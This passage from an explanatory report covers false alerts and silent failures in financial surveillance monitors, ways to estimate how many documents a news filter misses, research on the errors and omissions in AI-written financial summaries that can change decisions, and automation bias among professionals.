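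A false alarm takes up a minute of an analyst's time, worth $2 in salary. When time is limited, the analyst could have spent that minute reading another alert. If the last alert they have time for has a 10% chance of being material, reading one with a 2% chance instead is a worse use of the minute, even though 2% is far above the 0.1% cut-off.

Sorting the alerts by probability solves much of this problem. If the strict filter is the same model with a higher threshold, its 85 alerts are the top 85 on the wide filter's list. The analyst can start at the top and stop when time runs out. Sorting helps less when alerts arrive one by one and need an immediate response, as they do for traders.

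Another solution is to set the threshold according to the number of staff. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, sets it so that the alerts would keep five analysts fully busy, then assigns six. Without public data on reviewers' accuracy, it assumes that an analyst who sees a true alert about a hijacked account blocks the payment 85% of the time. If that figure applied to the wide filter, recall for the filter and the reader together would be about 77% instead of 90%.

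A threshold set without regard to staffing can produce far more alerts than analysts can review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates that in one hypothetical scenario, a set of simple rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. If each alert takes 20 minutes and analysts work six hours per shift, as the study assumes, reviewing them all would take nearly 30,000 analysts. A real team would have to pick a few alerts arbitrarily, and according to the study, this biases which cases get investigated. In the same scenario, a trained model produced about 255 alerts, which around 14 analysts could review.

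### Alert fatigue in compliance

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention among people who receive too many alerts, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of cybersecurity research, proposes ways to measure it, including the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision and how often analysts mistake a harmless event for an attack. A team has alert fatigue when such a measure exceeds the limit the team has set.

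In finance, the best-known figures on false alerts come from systems that look for money laundering. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites reports that 95% to 98% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false for both money laundering and suspicious trading.

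Some systems do better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank's search for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The bank's old rules already had a precision of 61%. A new model raised this to over 89% in a month of live use by three analysts. The analysts also found that short explanations written by a language model made the alerts less tiring to review.

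A high share of false alerts doesn't prove that a system is badly designed, since even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when true cases are rare. Figures on false alerts make it plausible that tired analysts dismiss some true ones, but they don't show how many, because they measure workload rather than how carefully analysts review each alert.

Trained models can reduce the workload by screening the alerts that rules produce. The 2021 study did this with data from a real bank and removed 80% of false alerts while keeping over 90% of true ones. If 50 of 1,000 alerts were true, about 235 alerts would remain, including at least 45 true ones. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, reports a less favourable trade-off at the Norwegian bank DNB, where a model halved manual reviews and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Screening can't recover cases for which the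 rules raised no alert, so the whole process catches a smaller share of true cases than the screening step keeps.

Results from test data can make the improvement look larger than it would be in practice. In the synthetic data used in the *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms* study, 20% of accounts were suspicious. One model caught 60% of those accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, so half of the accounts it flagged were suspicious (a precision of 50%). If only 0.5% of accounts were suspicious, the same model would have a precision of about 2%.

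### Monitors that fail silently

Users notice when a system sends too many alerts, but if a fault stops the alerts, they may think that nothing has happened. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter for financial firms, describes three such failures without naming the firms. All three involved software that looks for market abuse, such as insider dealing (trading on important information before it is public).

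Firm A bought a monitor that raised an alert about insider dealing only if a share price moved sharply and news came out, both together. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the monitor raised no insider-dealing alerts for over three years. The firm had not done the testing that would have revealed this, and it found out when the regulator asked about some suspicious trades that it had not reported.

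Firm B wrote its own monitor for corporate bonds, which was supposed to raise an alert if a bond's price moved sharply within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it did so only if the firm also traded the bond on the day of the price move. If a client bought a bond on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, there was no alert unless the firm also traded that bond on Wednesday. The mistake made little difference for bonds that the firm traded every day, but could hide insider dealing in bonds that it traded rarely. The firm discovered the mistake several years later, when a member of the trading staff reported a concern and the compliance team found that the monitor had not raised an alert.

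Firm C let some clients send orders directly to an exchange. It believed its monitor received a daily record of these orders, but for several years the monitor did not. Orders that went through the firm still reached the monitor and produced alerts.

Firms B and C felt reassured because their monitors kept producing alerts. Firm B's alerts were good, and some led to reports to the regulator. But alerts come only from the part of a system that works. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts a month about frequently traded bonds, and 20 of them are true. Its precision is 20% whether it misses fifty cases in other bonds or none. The firms couldn't have spotted the problem from the number of alerts either, because the faults had been there from the start and there was no earlier, higher number to compare it with. Firm A had a better clue because its monitor had never raised an alert in three years,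 which meant that either the monitor was broken or the business was unusually quiet.

A fault that begins later may show up as a change in the number of alerts. In March 2026 the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 for failing to monitor trades on a new platform properly. The automated monitor never received 2,194 trades worth $3.05 billion, which produced 2,916 alerts when the firm later ran them through it (FCA, 2026). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell* notes that trades had risen by about 45% while alerts fell by 42%. Alerts per trade had therefore dropped by 60%, but the monthly reports to the board did not compare alert numbers over time.

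Even after the platform was connected, a client made £3.36 million by buying before news of a possible sale of a company. The monitor didn't raise an insider-dealing alert because it looked back only seven days from the news.

Such problems remain common. Reed Smith's *FCA outlines focus areas for buy-side and sell-side firms* lists incomplete data feeds, badly set alerts and weak testing among the faults the FCA was still finding in 2026. Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026) reports that in November the FCA warned large banks about failures that had left unnoticed gaps in monitoring.

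### Looking for missed documents

The most direct check is to give the system a document that should trigger an alert and see whether it does. One made-up news story and price move would have exposed Firm A's missing feed on the first day. Firm B needed a more specific test, using a bond it did not trade on the day of the price move. For a news filter, useful test documents include a report in a minor language, a story that names a subsidiary but not its parent, and a story with important news in its ninth paragraph.

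Firms can create such documents the way Harris did, by having experts invent plausible events and a language model write them up in different styles. They should run the tests on a separate copy of the system, so that no trader acts on an invented profit warning. The main weakness of test documents is that they only catch failures someone has thought of. When the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested one type of monitor, about half of the banks concentrated on settings such as thresholds. Testing of this kind could easily miss a coding mistake or a missing feed.

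A second check, called reconciliation, compares what a source sent with what the system received. If a newspaper published 120 articles on Tuesday and the filter processed 80, someone should look for the other 40. Counts for each source matter more than the total, because one small newspaper can disappear from a feed of over a million stories without visibly changing the total. Reconciliation would have caught the faults at Firm C and Dinosaur within days. It can't find an article that arrived but got too low a score.

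Firms can also find missed documents by working backwards from later events. *Towards systematic intraday news screening* (2023) looks for moments when trading in a large U.S. company suddenly changes from calm to busy, and picks out the Bloomberg news published around that time. A firm could do the same and check whether its filter had rejected any of those stories. It would need to search the full feed, because the news its filter selected would not include the documents it missed. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) starts from all Dow Jones news published during sudden market moves and uses a language model to judge which items mattered.

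This method finds only news that somebody noticed. If a report is so obscure that no one trades on it, the price doesn't move and nobody goes back to look. Prices can also take days to reflect a story that was not at the top of the screen, so a search of the minutes around the price move may miss the cause. A client's indictment may not move any price, so compliance teams need to work back from other events, such as regulators' questions, colleagues' concerns and published enforcement cases. Firms A and B discovered their problems this way.

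These checks depend on the system's testing tools. In September 2026, a Nasdaq monitoring system used in the Asia-Pacific region had a month-long fault. Its alerts came back, but users still had trouble with the tools for testing and adjusting them, according to *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* (Clancy, 2026).

### Sampling rejected documents

The only one of these methods that can estimate how many documents a filter misses is to read a random sample of those it rejected. Lawyers do this when software helps them search millions of documents for evidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) uses the term elusion for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains how to get from there to recall. Reviewers take one random sample from the documents the filter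 selected and another from those it rejected, and use them to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group:

recall = relevant documents selected ÷ (relevant documents selected + relevant documents rejected)

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this works whatever technology selected the documents. A fund that can obtain the rejected documents can therefore check a vendor's filter without knowing how the filter works.

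Material documents are so rare that a random sample of rejected documents can easily miss them. In the example, the wide filter rejects 9,457 documents a day, of which 5 are material. A random sample of 300 has an 85% chance of containing none of the 5, so finding none does not show that the filter misses nothing.

If a sample of n documents contains no material ones, the true share of material documents could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes this shortcut, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true share is q, the chance of finding no material documents in the sample is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. That chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3, which makes q about 3 ÷ n.

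If a sample of 300 rejected documents contains no material ones, the estimate is that at most 1% of all rejected documents are material. The filter rejects 9,457 documents a day, so it could be missing about 95 material ones. It finds 45, so its recall could be as low as 32%.

| Rejected documents read, none material | Reading time at a minute each | Missed documents a day could be as many as | Recall could be as low as |
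|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | 95 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 28 | 61% |
| 2,400 | 40 hours | 12 | 79% |

Lawyers often use samples of about 2,400 documents because these give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin is large here, because 2% of 9,457 documents is 189, nearly four times the number of material documents in the day's news.

Combining samples over time makes the estimate more useful. If the firm reads 300 rejected documents on each of 20 working days, the 6,000 documents should contain about three material ones. Finding three would suggest about 5 missed documents a day, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 14, which would put recall between 76% and 98%. This takes 100 hours of reading and assumes that the filter and the news stay much the same for a month.

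The firm can also sample more heavily where it expects to find missed documents. Suppose 4 of the 5 missed documents are among the 945 that scored just below the threshold. A sample of 300 from that group would have a 78% chance of containing at least one, compared with 15% for a sample from all the rejected documents. To estimate the total number missed, the firm must then weight each missed document it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection, as with the clicks in the earlier section on ranking. The firm still needs to sample documents with the lowest scores or no score, because an article without the carmaker's tag may not have been scored.

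Reviewers' mistakes can inflate the estimate. If they wrongly judge one immaterial document in a hundred to be material, a sample of 300 will produce about three false finds, and the firm would estimate 95 missed documents a day when the true number is 5. A second person should therefore check every find before the firm calculates the estimate.

A sample of rejected documents can't include documents the platform never collected. The firm could find these only by comparing the feed with outside sources or by investigating after an event such as the carmaker stopping production.

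## What machine summaries leave out or get wrong

Even when a document passes the filter, a machine summary can leave out its most important fact. Readers then miss that fact, much as if they had never received the document, but think they know what the document contains.

### How software writes a summary

The software first selects the text the model will receive. If a document is short enough, the model gets all of it. For longer material, the software may search for relevant passages and supply only those, or cut the document into pieces, summarise each one and join the results. Both methods can lose information. If the search misses a passage containing a caveat, the summary will leave the caveat out. A model that processes one piece at a time can't connect a rise in profit on page 3 with the property sale on page 40 that explains it.

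When a tool summarizes several articles, it also selects which ones to include. Bloomberg's AI Summary, for example, covers only the most relevant news about each company, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg expands GenAI summary options on Terminal*, so an article that the tool doesn't classify as relevant enough doesn't affect the summary.

The model also gets instructions, including a length limit. In the experiments described below, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026, *When Summaries Distort Decisions*) told the model to write exactly 20 bullet points with one fact each, choosing the most material facts and omitting the rest. This shortens a section of a quarterly report from roughly 6,000 words to about 250.

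Many older summarization programs copied whole sentences from the source, so they couldn't misstate a figure, although they could pick a sentence that was misleading on its own. A language model writes new sentences a word or part of a word at a time, choosing what is likely to come next given the source and what it has already written. Its summaries are shorter and smoother, but a likely word can be wrong, so a summary might give last year's figure instead of this year's.

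Amanda Stent, Bloomberg's head of AI strategy and research, told Technology Magazine (2026) that the company builds checks for each kind of task, many of them fixed rules. One tests whether everything in the summary of a paragraph came from that paragraph. *Inside the Bloomberg Terminal's AI* (Nihill, 2025) also mentions entailment checks, which test whether the source supports what the summary states. Bloomberg's experts evaluate news summaries too, and use the results to improve the model, according to *Bloomberg Launches GenAI New Summaries* (Lambert, 2025). Checks for inserted or unsupported content are much less suited to finding omissions, because they start from what is in the summary.

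### Kinds of error

Suppose the carmaker's finance chief makes this statement on an earnings call:

> Operating profit rose 12% to €1.12 billion in the third quarter, including €90 million from the sale of a depot in Spain. Deliveries in Europe fell 3%. The fire at our wiring supplier in Slovakia did not affect the quarter, but it will reduce production in the fourth, and we can't yet say by how much. Subject to that, we are keeping our full-year target of €4 billion. Orders for our electric van doubled, from a low base.

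A summary could get this wrong in many ways:

| Error | Faulty summary | Original statement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Profit rose 21% | 12% |
| Wrong date | The fire will reduce third-quarter production | Fourth-quarter production |
| Wrong company | A fire at one of the carmaker's own factories | A supplier's factory |
| Wrong cause | Profit rose because van orders doubled | No link between the two |
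| Lost negation | The fire affected third-quarter results | It did not |
| Dropped qualifier | The company is keeping its full-year target | Subject to the effects of the fire |
| Too broad a claim | Deliveries fell 3% | Only in Europe |
| Omission | No mention of the depot sale | €90 million of the profit |

Researchers classify these errors in different ways. *FRED* (2025), a study of errors in financial text, has broad groups for mistakes about time, numbers, entities and relations (including cause and ownership). *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses ten types, which include most of the errors in the table, as well as invented details, conclusions that go beyond the text, and two separate claims merged into a false one. The list includes dropped qualifiers but not the omission of a whole fact, because it covers only claims that the source contradicts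 or doesn't support.

A summary can pass a check for false claims and still mislead. Here is one of the finance chief's statement:

> Operating profit rose 12% to €1.12 billion. The company is keeping its full-year target of €4 billion. Electric van orders doubled.

Each sentence repeats something the finance chief said, and a reader would probably conclude that the business is growing well and on course for the year. But profit a year earlier was €1 billion, so without the depot sale it would have risen by only 3%. The target depends on the cost of a fire, which nobody knows yet. Van orders may have doubled from 500 to 1,000, which would hardly matter to a large carmaker.

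Another summary, only two words longer, gives a very different impression:

> Operating profit rose 12%, mostly from a one-off property sale. A supplier fire will cut fourth-quarter production and could threaten the full-year target.

This version leaves out the size of the profit, the target figure and the van. Any summary this short has to leave out most of what was said, so the choice of facts matters as much as their accuracy.

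### Why omissions are harder to catch

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single claims, compares each with the source documents and recalculates figures where it can. It was best at checking claims about the attributes of companies and other entities, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 95.6%. It scored lowest on numerical claims, at 88.1%. Numbers may be harder to check because a filing often contains several similar figures for different periods, divisions or units.

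Another approach is to have the model write several summaries and look for disagreements between them. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested this by having a model summarise 171 invented financial texts ten times each. Most of the texts were full of similar names and figures meant to cause mistakes. For 99% of the texts where the model made an error, all ten summaries had the same meaning by the researchers' basic measure, so looking for disagreements revealed almost none of the errors.

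That measure is crude because it treats two summaries as having the same meaning if their vectors are similar enough, so two paragraphs that differ in one figure could easily be treated as equivalent. A finer measure of similarity scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4 and 0.47 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Both approaches examine what the summary contains. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI checkers can also notice what is missing. They used notes of medical consultations, which, like summaries of earnings calls, condense a conversation. They made faulty copies of good notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. Eight AI checker designs then scored the notes against the consultation transcripts.

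When a fact had been added or altered, the checkers scored the faulty note lower than the good one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. That fell to between 50% and 63% when a fact was missing, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not solve the problem.

Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Their checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes that had omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of good notes. Another flagged 36.9% and so still missed more than three in five, with false alarms on 6.2% of good notes.

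Anyone using a list of facts also needs a way to tell which ones matter. Without written rules, two models grading the importance of medical details agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. They agreed much more when given rules. A financial firm would need its own rules, and perhaps different ones for traders and compliance staff.

### Bloomberg's corrections in early 2025

Bloomberg launched its AI news summaries in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen of them by late March, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One of these, on a story about President Trump's tariffs on cars, gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The article itself had correctly reported that Trump would announce the car tariffs as soon as that day.

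The Washington Times (2025) did its own count using a Google search and found at least 20 stories whose summaries had been removed after publication. The two counts probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. One removed summary had wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Another failed to attribute a claim about when tariffs would start, and without that qualifier, somebody's expectation reads as fact.

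Bloomberg responded that it published thousands of articles a day and that "currently 99 percent" of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. Siegler quotes this statement in the blog post *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem* and objects to putting a feature with even a 1% failure rate so prominently on the page.

The counts and the percentage measure different things. The counts are minimums, because they include a summary only if somebody notices the error, Bloomberg corrects or removes the summary, and a reporter finds the notice. They also don't give an error rate, because Bloomberg didn't say how many summaries it had published.

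Bloomberg didn't say in its statement what standards the 99% figure was based on, who judged the summaries or how many they checked. "Currently" may mean that the rate was lower in the first weeks. A summary that left out an important caveat might also have met the standards, since the examples in the press all concern false or unattributed statements.

The two figures can't both describe the same errors unless Bloomberg used the tool on far fewer articles than its output suggests. If 3,000 articles a day had summaries and 1% of those fell short, there would be 30 failures a day, but the three dozen corrections built up over about ten weeks. They would amount to 1% only if Bloomberg had published about 3,600 summaries in that time, or roughly 70 per working day. Otherwise, most of the substandard summaries never led to a correction that reporters found. Some may have had faults too small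 to correct, and journalists may have caught others before publication.

Bloomberg said its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, both before and after publication. But *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff told the media newsletter Status they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors.

Bloomberg does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure. It has since described in interviews how it checks its summaries, but that doesn't show how often they are wrong. The 2025 figures are a weak guide to the tool's current accuracy, since both the models and the checks may have improved.

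### When a summary changes the decision

Lee and colleagues tested whether a summary leads its reader to the same conclusion as the original, which error counts don't measure. They used 300 sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. The documents were for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025 and came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large U.S. companies. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the main set of summaries, and two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the decision-makers.

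Each decision model read either the original or the summary and estimated what it implied for the company's shares over the next quarter. It divided 100% between three outcomes:

- bear, a loss of more than 5%
- neutral, a return between −5% and +5%
- bull, a gain of more than 5%

The researchers repeated this three times for each text, averaged the probabilities, and took the outcome with the highest average as the decision. They counted a decision flip whenever the summary led to a different decision from the original.

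Language models can also give different answers when they read the same text twice, so the researchers had each model reread the originals to see how many decisions would change without any summary.

| What the decision model read | Flips, report sections | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |

These figures are averages for the two decision models. They mean that decisions changed for about 94 of the 300 report sections after plain summaries and 21 after rereading. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), an investment strategist's account of the study, puts Gemini's rate of change on rereading at about 11% for report sections. Since the average was 7.0%, Claude's must have been about 3%. Plain summaries changed 33.0% of Gemini's decisions and 29.9% of Claude's, about three times as many as rereading for Gemini and ten times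 as many for Claude.

Some flips are only partial reversals. Klement describes flips as changes from buy to sell or from sell to buy, but the study also counts changes between neutral and either of the other outcomes. A fund manager might sell all their shares after moving from "bull" to "bear", but might just not buy more after moving from "bull" to "neutral".

A flip can also result from a tiny change in the probabilities. Suppose a model reads the original and gives 40% to neutral, 38% to bull and 22% to bear. After reading the summary, it gives 38% to neutral and 40% to bull. The decision flips, although the model's view has hardly changed. The researchers therefore also measured how far the probabilities moved:

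distance = ½ × (change in bear + change in neutral + change in bull)

Each change counts as positive whether the probability rose or fell. In this example the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. For report sections, the average distance was 0.153 with a plain summary and 0.050 on rereading. For earnings calls, the averages were 0.128 and 0.041. Summaries moved the probabilities about three times as far as rereading did, so the extra flips did not come only from small shifts between nearly tied probabilities.

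Other ways of shortening the text did no better overall. When the software summarised each piece of a document separately, 30.1% of decisions flipped for report sections and 29.8% for calls. Two programs that delete words judged to carry little information did worst, with flip rates between 41% and 60%. Their output was about as long as the summaries, but the many missing words may have made it hard to interpret.

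The choice of summarising model also mattered. The researchers compared plain summaries from four models and found that, on average, summaries from two different models led to the same decision for about 75% of documents. Some models tended to make the news look better and others worse. Two funds that use different summarisers could therefore reach different decisions on roughly one company in four, even if they start from the same filings and use the same model to judge the summaries.

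### How context disappears

The researchers suspected that summaries kept the main results but dropped the facts needed to interpret them. They split each document into single facts and had a model sort these into three groups. Headline facts are the main signals, such as a 12% rise in profit. Context facts affect how to interpret a headline fact, such as the depot sale behind most of that rise. Boilerplate is routine background and legal wording.

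Context made up 25% of the facts in the report sections but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which were shorter and so left more room for context in the summaries.

To test whether this loss caused the flips, the researchers took summaries that had flipped a decision and put back some of the missing facts. For comparison, they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same document.

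| Facts put back | Original decision restored, report sections | Original decision restored, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37% | 33% |
| Boilerplate or random | 16–19% | 19–27% |

For report sections, putting back the missing context restored the original decision about twice as often as the other facts did. This is good evidence that missing context causes some flips, but it probably isn't the main cause of most, because 63% of the flipped decisions stayed flipped even with the context back. For earnings calls, context had a much smaller advantage over the other facts.

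The way the facts were labelled also makes the result a little less surprising. The labelling model had to judge whether removing a fact would change how the decision model interpreted a headline, so the context group is partly defined as the facts that ought to affect the decision. The experiment confirms that they often do, but a summariser can't easily use the same method without first listing and labelling every fact.

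The researchers varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 of the documents. Longer summaries changed the probabilities less, particularly above 20 bullets, but even 40-bullet summaries reversed many more decisions than rereading did.

### Asking for caveats and comparing summaries

The simplest remedy was to change the model's instructions, telling it to keep the comparison that gives each number its meaning and to include caveats that would materially change the interpretation. The summaries were almost exactly as long as before.

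| Method | Flips, report sections | Flips, earnings calls | Cost for all 300 report sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 |
| Summary that keeps context | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 |
| Two models' plain summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 |
| Two summaries with context, checked against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 |

The new instructions removed about a third of the flips for report sections. With Gemini as the decision model, the reduction was 11.7 percentage points (95% range 5.3 to 17.7). For earnings calls, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance with either decision model.

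The two sets of instructions differed in more than the request for caveats. The plain ones required exactly one fact per bullet point, which almost forces a model to separate a result from its explanation, so a vendor's ordinary instructions might do better. The new instructions also told the model that another model would make an investment judgement from the summary, and asked it to preserve the direction of the original. Stating the purpose may have helped as much as asking for caveats, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

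The last method in the table has an AI agent compare two summaries with the source. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary using the new instructions. The agent looks for claims or omissions on which the summaries differ, searches the original for the relevant words and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks before choosing the summary that exaggerates less or, if the two are about equal, the one that covers more of the important material.

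Lee and colleagues give an example from an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Managers said that Golden Dome, a possible source of new business, was fluid and couldn't be quantified yet. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further losses on older programmes. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The agent chose the other summary, which included both the uncertainty and the warning. Gemini's decision was neutral when based on the original or the chosen summary, but bullish when based on the rejected one.

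The agent has to choose one summary without editing it. The researchers allowed edits in early trials, but these tended to remove context and made the results worse.

Having the agent check two summaries gave the lowest average flip rates, but its advantage over the new instructions alone could be due to chance. Most of the improvement for report sections therefore seems to come from the instructions, which any firm that writes its own instructions could copy. The agent can also miss a caveat that both summaries leave out, because it focuses on their differences.

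The checked summaries are cheap, at about 3 cents per report section compared with 2.2 cents for plain ones. But about one decision in five still flipped, roughly three times as many as on rereading, so none of these methods makes a short summary a safe replacement for the document.

### How far the results apply

Models made all the decisions in the study, so the flip rates don't show how often a human analyst would change their mind. The decision models had to ignore share prices and anything they already knew about the company. An analyst who has followed the carmaker for years may remember the depot sale and notice that the summary omits it. But an analyst may also trust a smooth summary too much (see the next section). The test is directly relevant to the growing amount of financial software that passes summaries from one model to another.

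The study used small, cheap models. Stronger ones might choose facts better, but the study didn't test this. The summaries were also very short, at about 4% of the length of the originals, though Bloomberg's three-point news summaries are often even shorter. All the companies were very large, and their filings may be longer and more complicated than those of smaller companies.

The study uses the decision based on the original report as the standard, so it counts any different decision as a flip, even a better one. The original may itself mislead, since managers write their reports to make a good impression, and a summary that leaves out their excuses could improve the decision.

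One part of the study tested the checked summaries against share returns, using a commercial product that forecasts returns for institutional investors. The researchers measured how closely the product's ranking of companies matched their ranking by actual return in the next quarter. The checked summaries scored 8.3% higher than the original documents and 23.8% higher than plain summaries, which implies that plain summaries scored about 12.5% lower than the originals. This suggests that a good summary can help a model by removing distractions. But the test covered only three quarters, and the researchers gave only relative changes. An 8.3% improvement may mean little if the original score was close to zero, as it often is for forecasts of share returns.

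Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Several work for LinqAlpha, which sells AI research tools to investors, or for LG AI Research, part of the South Korean company LG. A vendor benefits from evidence that plain summaries are unreliable and that its own method is better. Others work for large financial firms, including J.P. Morgan, BlackRock and State Street. The paper includes its full instructions, so other researchers can repeat most of the tests, except the one run inside the commercial product.

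### Automatic summaries and managers' own

Companies often put their own summary at the top of an earnings release, and many people read only that. In *Automatic summarization of earnings releases* (2019), Cardinaels, Hollander and White compared such summaries with automatic ones for 78 releases. The automatic summaries were generally less positive than the managers' own, often without losing relevant information. In an experiment, individual investors who received an automatic summary gave the company a lower valuation.

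One of the releases the researchers examined came from the retailer Target, which had suffered a theft of customers' card data and was struggling in Canada. When they asked people what was missing from each summary, about 35% said the managers' summary lacked important information about these two problems, compared with 19% for the automatic one.

The automatic summary in this comparison came from LexRank, a program that copies the sentences most similar to the rest of the document. It can include bad news simply because the same words appear often in the document. In another Target release, LexRank picked a sentence about a 5.4% fall in sales, partly because the rest of the release often mentioned "sales" and the sale of the company's pharmacy business. When the researchers deleted some of those words elsewhere in the release, LexRank dropped the sentence. Such a program has no incentive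 to favour the company, but it doesn't measure how important a sentence is, and managers could influence it by repeating the phrases they want in the summary.

The finding may not apply to language models, which choose facts differently. As described earlier, they give somewhat more weight to the start of a document, where companies put their best news. Cardinaels and colleagues do not claim that less positive summaries are more accurate. Managers may write the full release cautiously to avoid lawsuits, in which case a faithful summary could be too negative.

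Their study is still useful because it compares automatic summaries with something people actually read. Lee and colleagues compare summaries with reading the full original, which is the right test for a person or program that would otherwise read everything. An analyst with fifteen companies reporting in the same week may not have time to read everything. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word report section takes 25 minutes, so fifteen would take more than six hours.

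With two and a quarter hours, the analyst can read five sections in full and spend a minute on the managers' own summary for each of the other ten companies. If they use AI summaries for those ten instead, and the study's rate of 31.5% applies, about three of the ten decisions will differ from those based on a full reading. The AI summaries are still better than the managers' summaries if the latter would have changed more than 31.5% of those decisions.

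But if the analyst stops reading the five sections and uses AI summaries for all fifteen companies, nearly five decisions will differ. Ignoring the two hours saved, the switch would then be worthwhile only if the managers' summaries changed more than 47% of the ten decisions. Neither study measured that rate. Researchers could estimate it for models by giving the same decision models each company's own highlights, or just the headline, and counting how many decisions change.

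## How professionals come to rely on filters and summaries

An analyst may start by using AI summaries only for companies they have no time to read about and end up using them for every company. Some of that reliance is sensible, because the tools are often right and save hours of work. It becomes a problem when people stop noticing the tools' mistakes.

### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong output, and an omission error is overlooking something because the machine did not flag it. A portfolio manager makes a commission error if they sell the carmaker's shares because a summary wrongly reports that the fire in Slovakia was at one of the carmaker's own factories. A manager who gets no alert about the fire, and so assumes that the carmaker's suppliers are fine, makes an omission error.

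People make both errors because checking takes attention. To catch a wrong summary, the manager has to compare it with the article, and to catch a missing alert, they have to search the documents that the filter rejected. Either check takes time from other work, while the machine's answer is already on the screen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. It found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

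Lack of time only partly explains this reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased people's dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it. Some people also make commission errors, which means following incorrect automated advice, after looking at all the information they need, apparently without taking it in.

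In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients, each of whom had one medicine on their list that would harm them. The software gave a correct warning for some patients and was switched off for others. For the rest, it missed the harmful medicine and flagged a safe one.

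| Software | Harmful medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warning | 77.8% | 64.3% |

When the software failed, the students missed many more harmful medicines than they did without it. The researchers had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the same screen. Longer lists of medicines and interruptions made no significant difference to either error.

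The same figures show why people may still be better off with an imperfect tool. If the software gives a correct warning for a share r of the harmful medicines and fails on the rest, the students miss

8.3% × r + 77.8% × (1 − r)

This is lower than the 49.1% that students miss without software when r is above about 41%. If r is 90%, they miss about 15%, and roughly half of those misses come from the one case in ten where the software fails. The calculation assumes that students would trust the software equally whatever its failure rate. The false warning may also have distracted them from the harmful medicine, so software that failed by giving no warning at all might do less damage.

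### Why a filter's omissions are harder to notice

The students could see every medicine on the list, whereas a filter hides the documents it rejects. Readers can check a wrong figure in a summary against the transcript, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an article that was filtered out.

This also distorts what people learn from experience. Over 250 working days, the filter in the earlier example finds 11,250 material documents and misses 1,250. If an analyst hears about only ten of the missed ones, perhaps because a client complains or a share price falls, the filter's recall will seem to be 99.9% instead of 90%. The analyst may object to the false alarms while wrongly believing that the filter misses almost nothing.

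### Analysts' reports after FactSet's AI launch

The most detailed evidence on how AI affects analysts' work comes from Xue and colleagues, who studied sell-side analysts' reports before and after FactSet launched Mercury in December 2023. The September 2026 version revises the study's earlier estimates and covers 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, produced by 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers. A report about three companies counts as three pairs.

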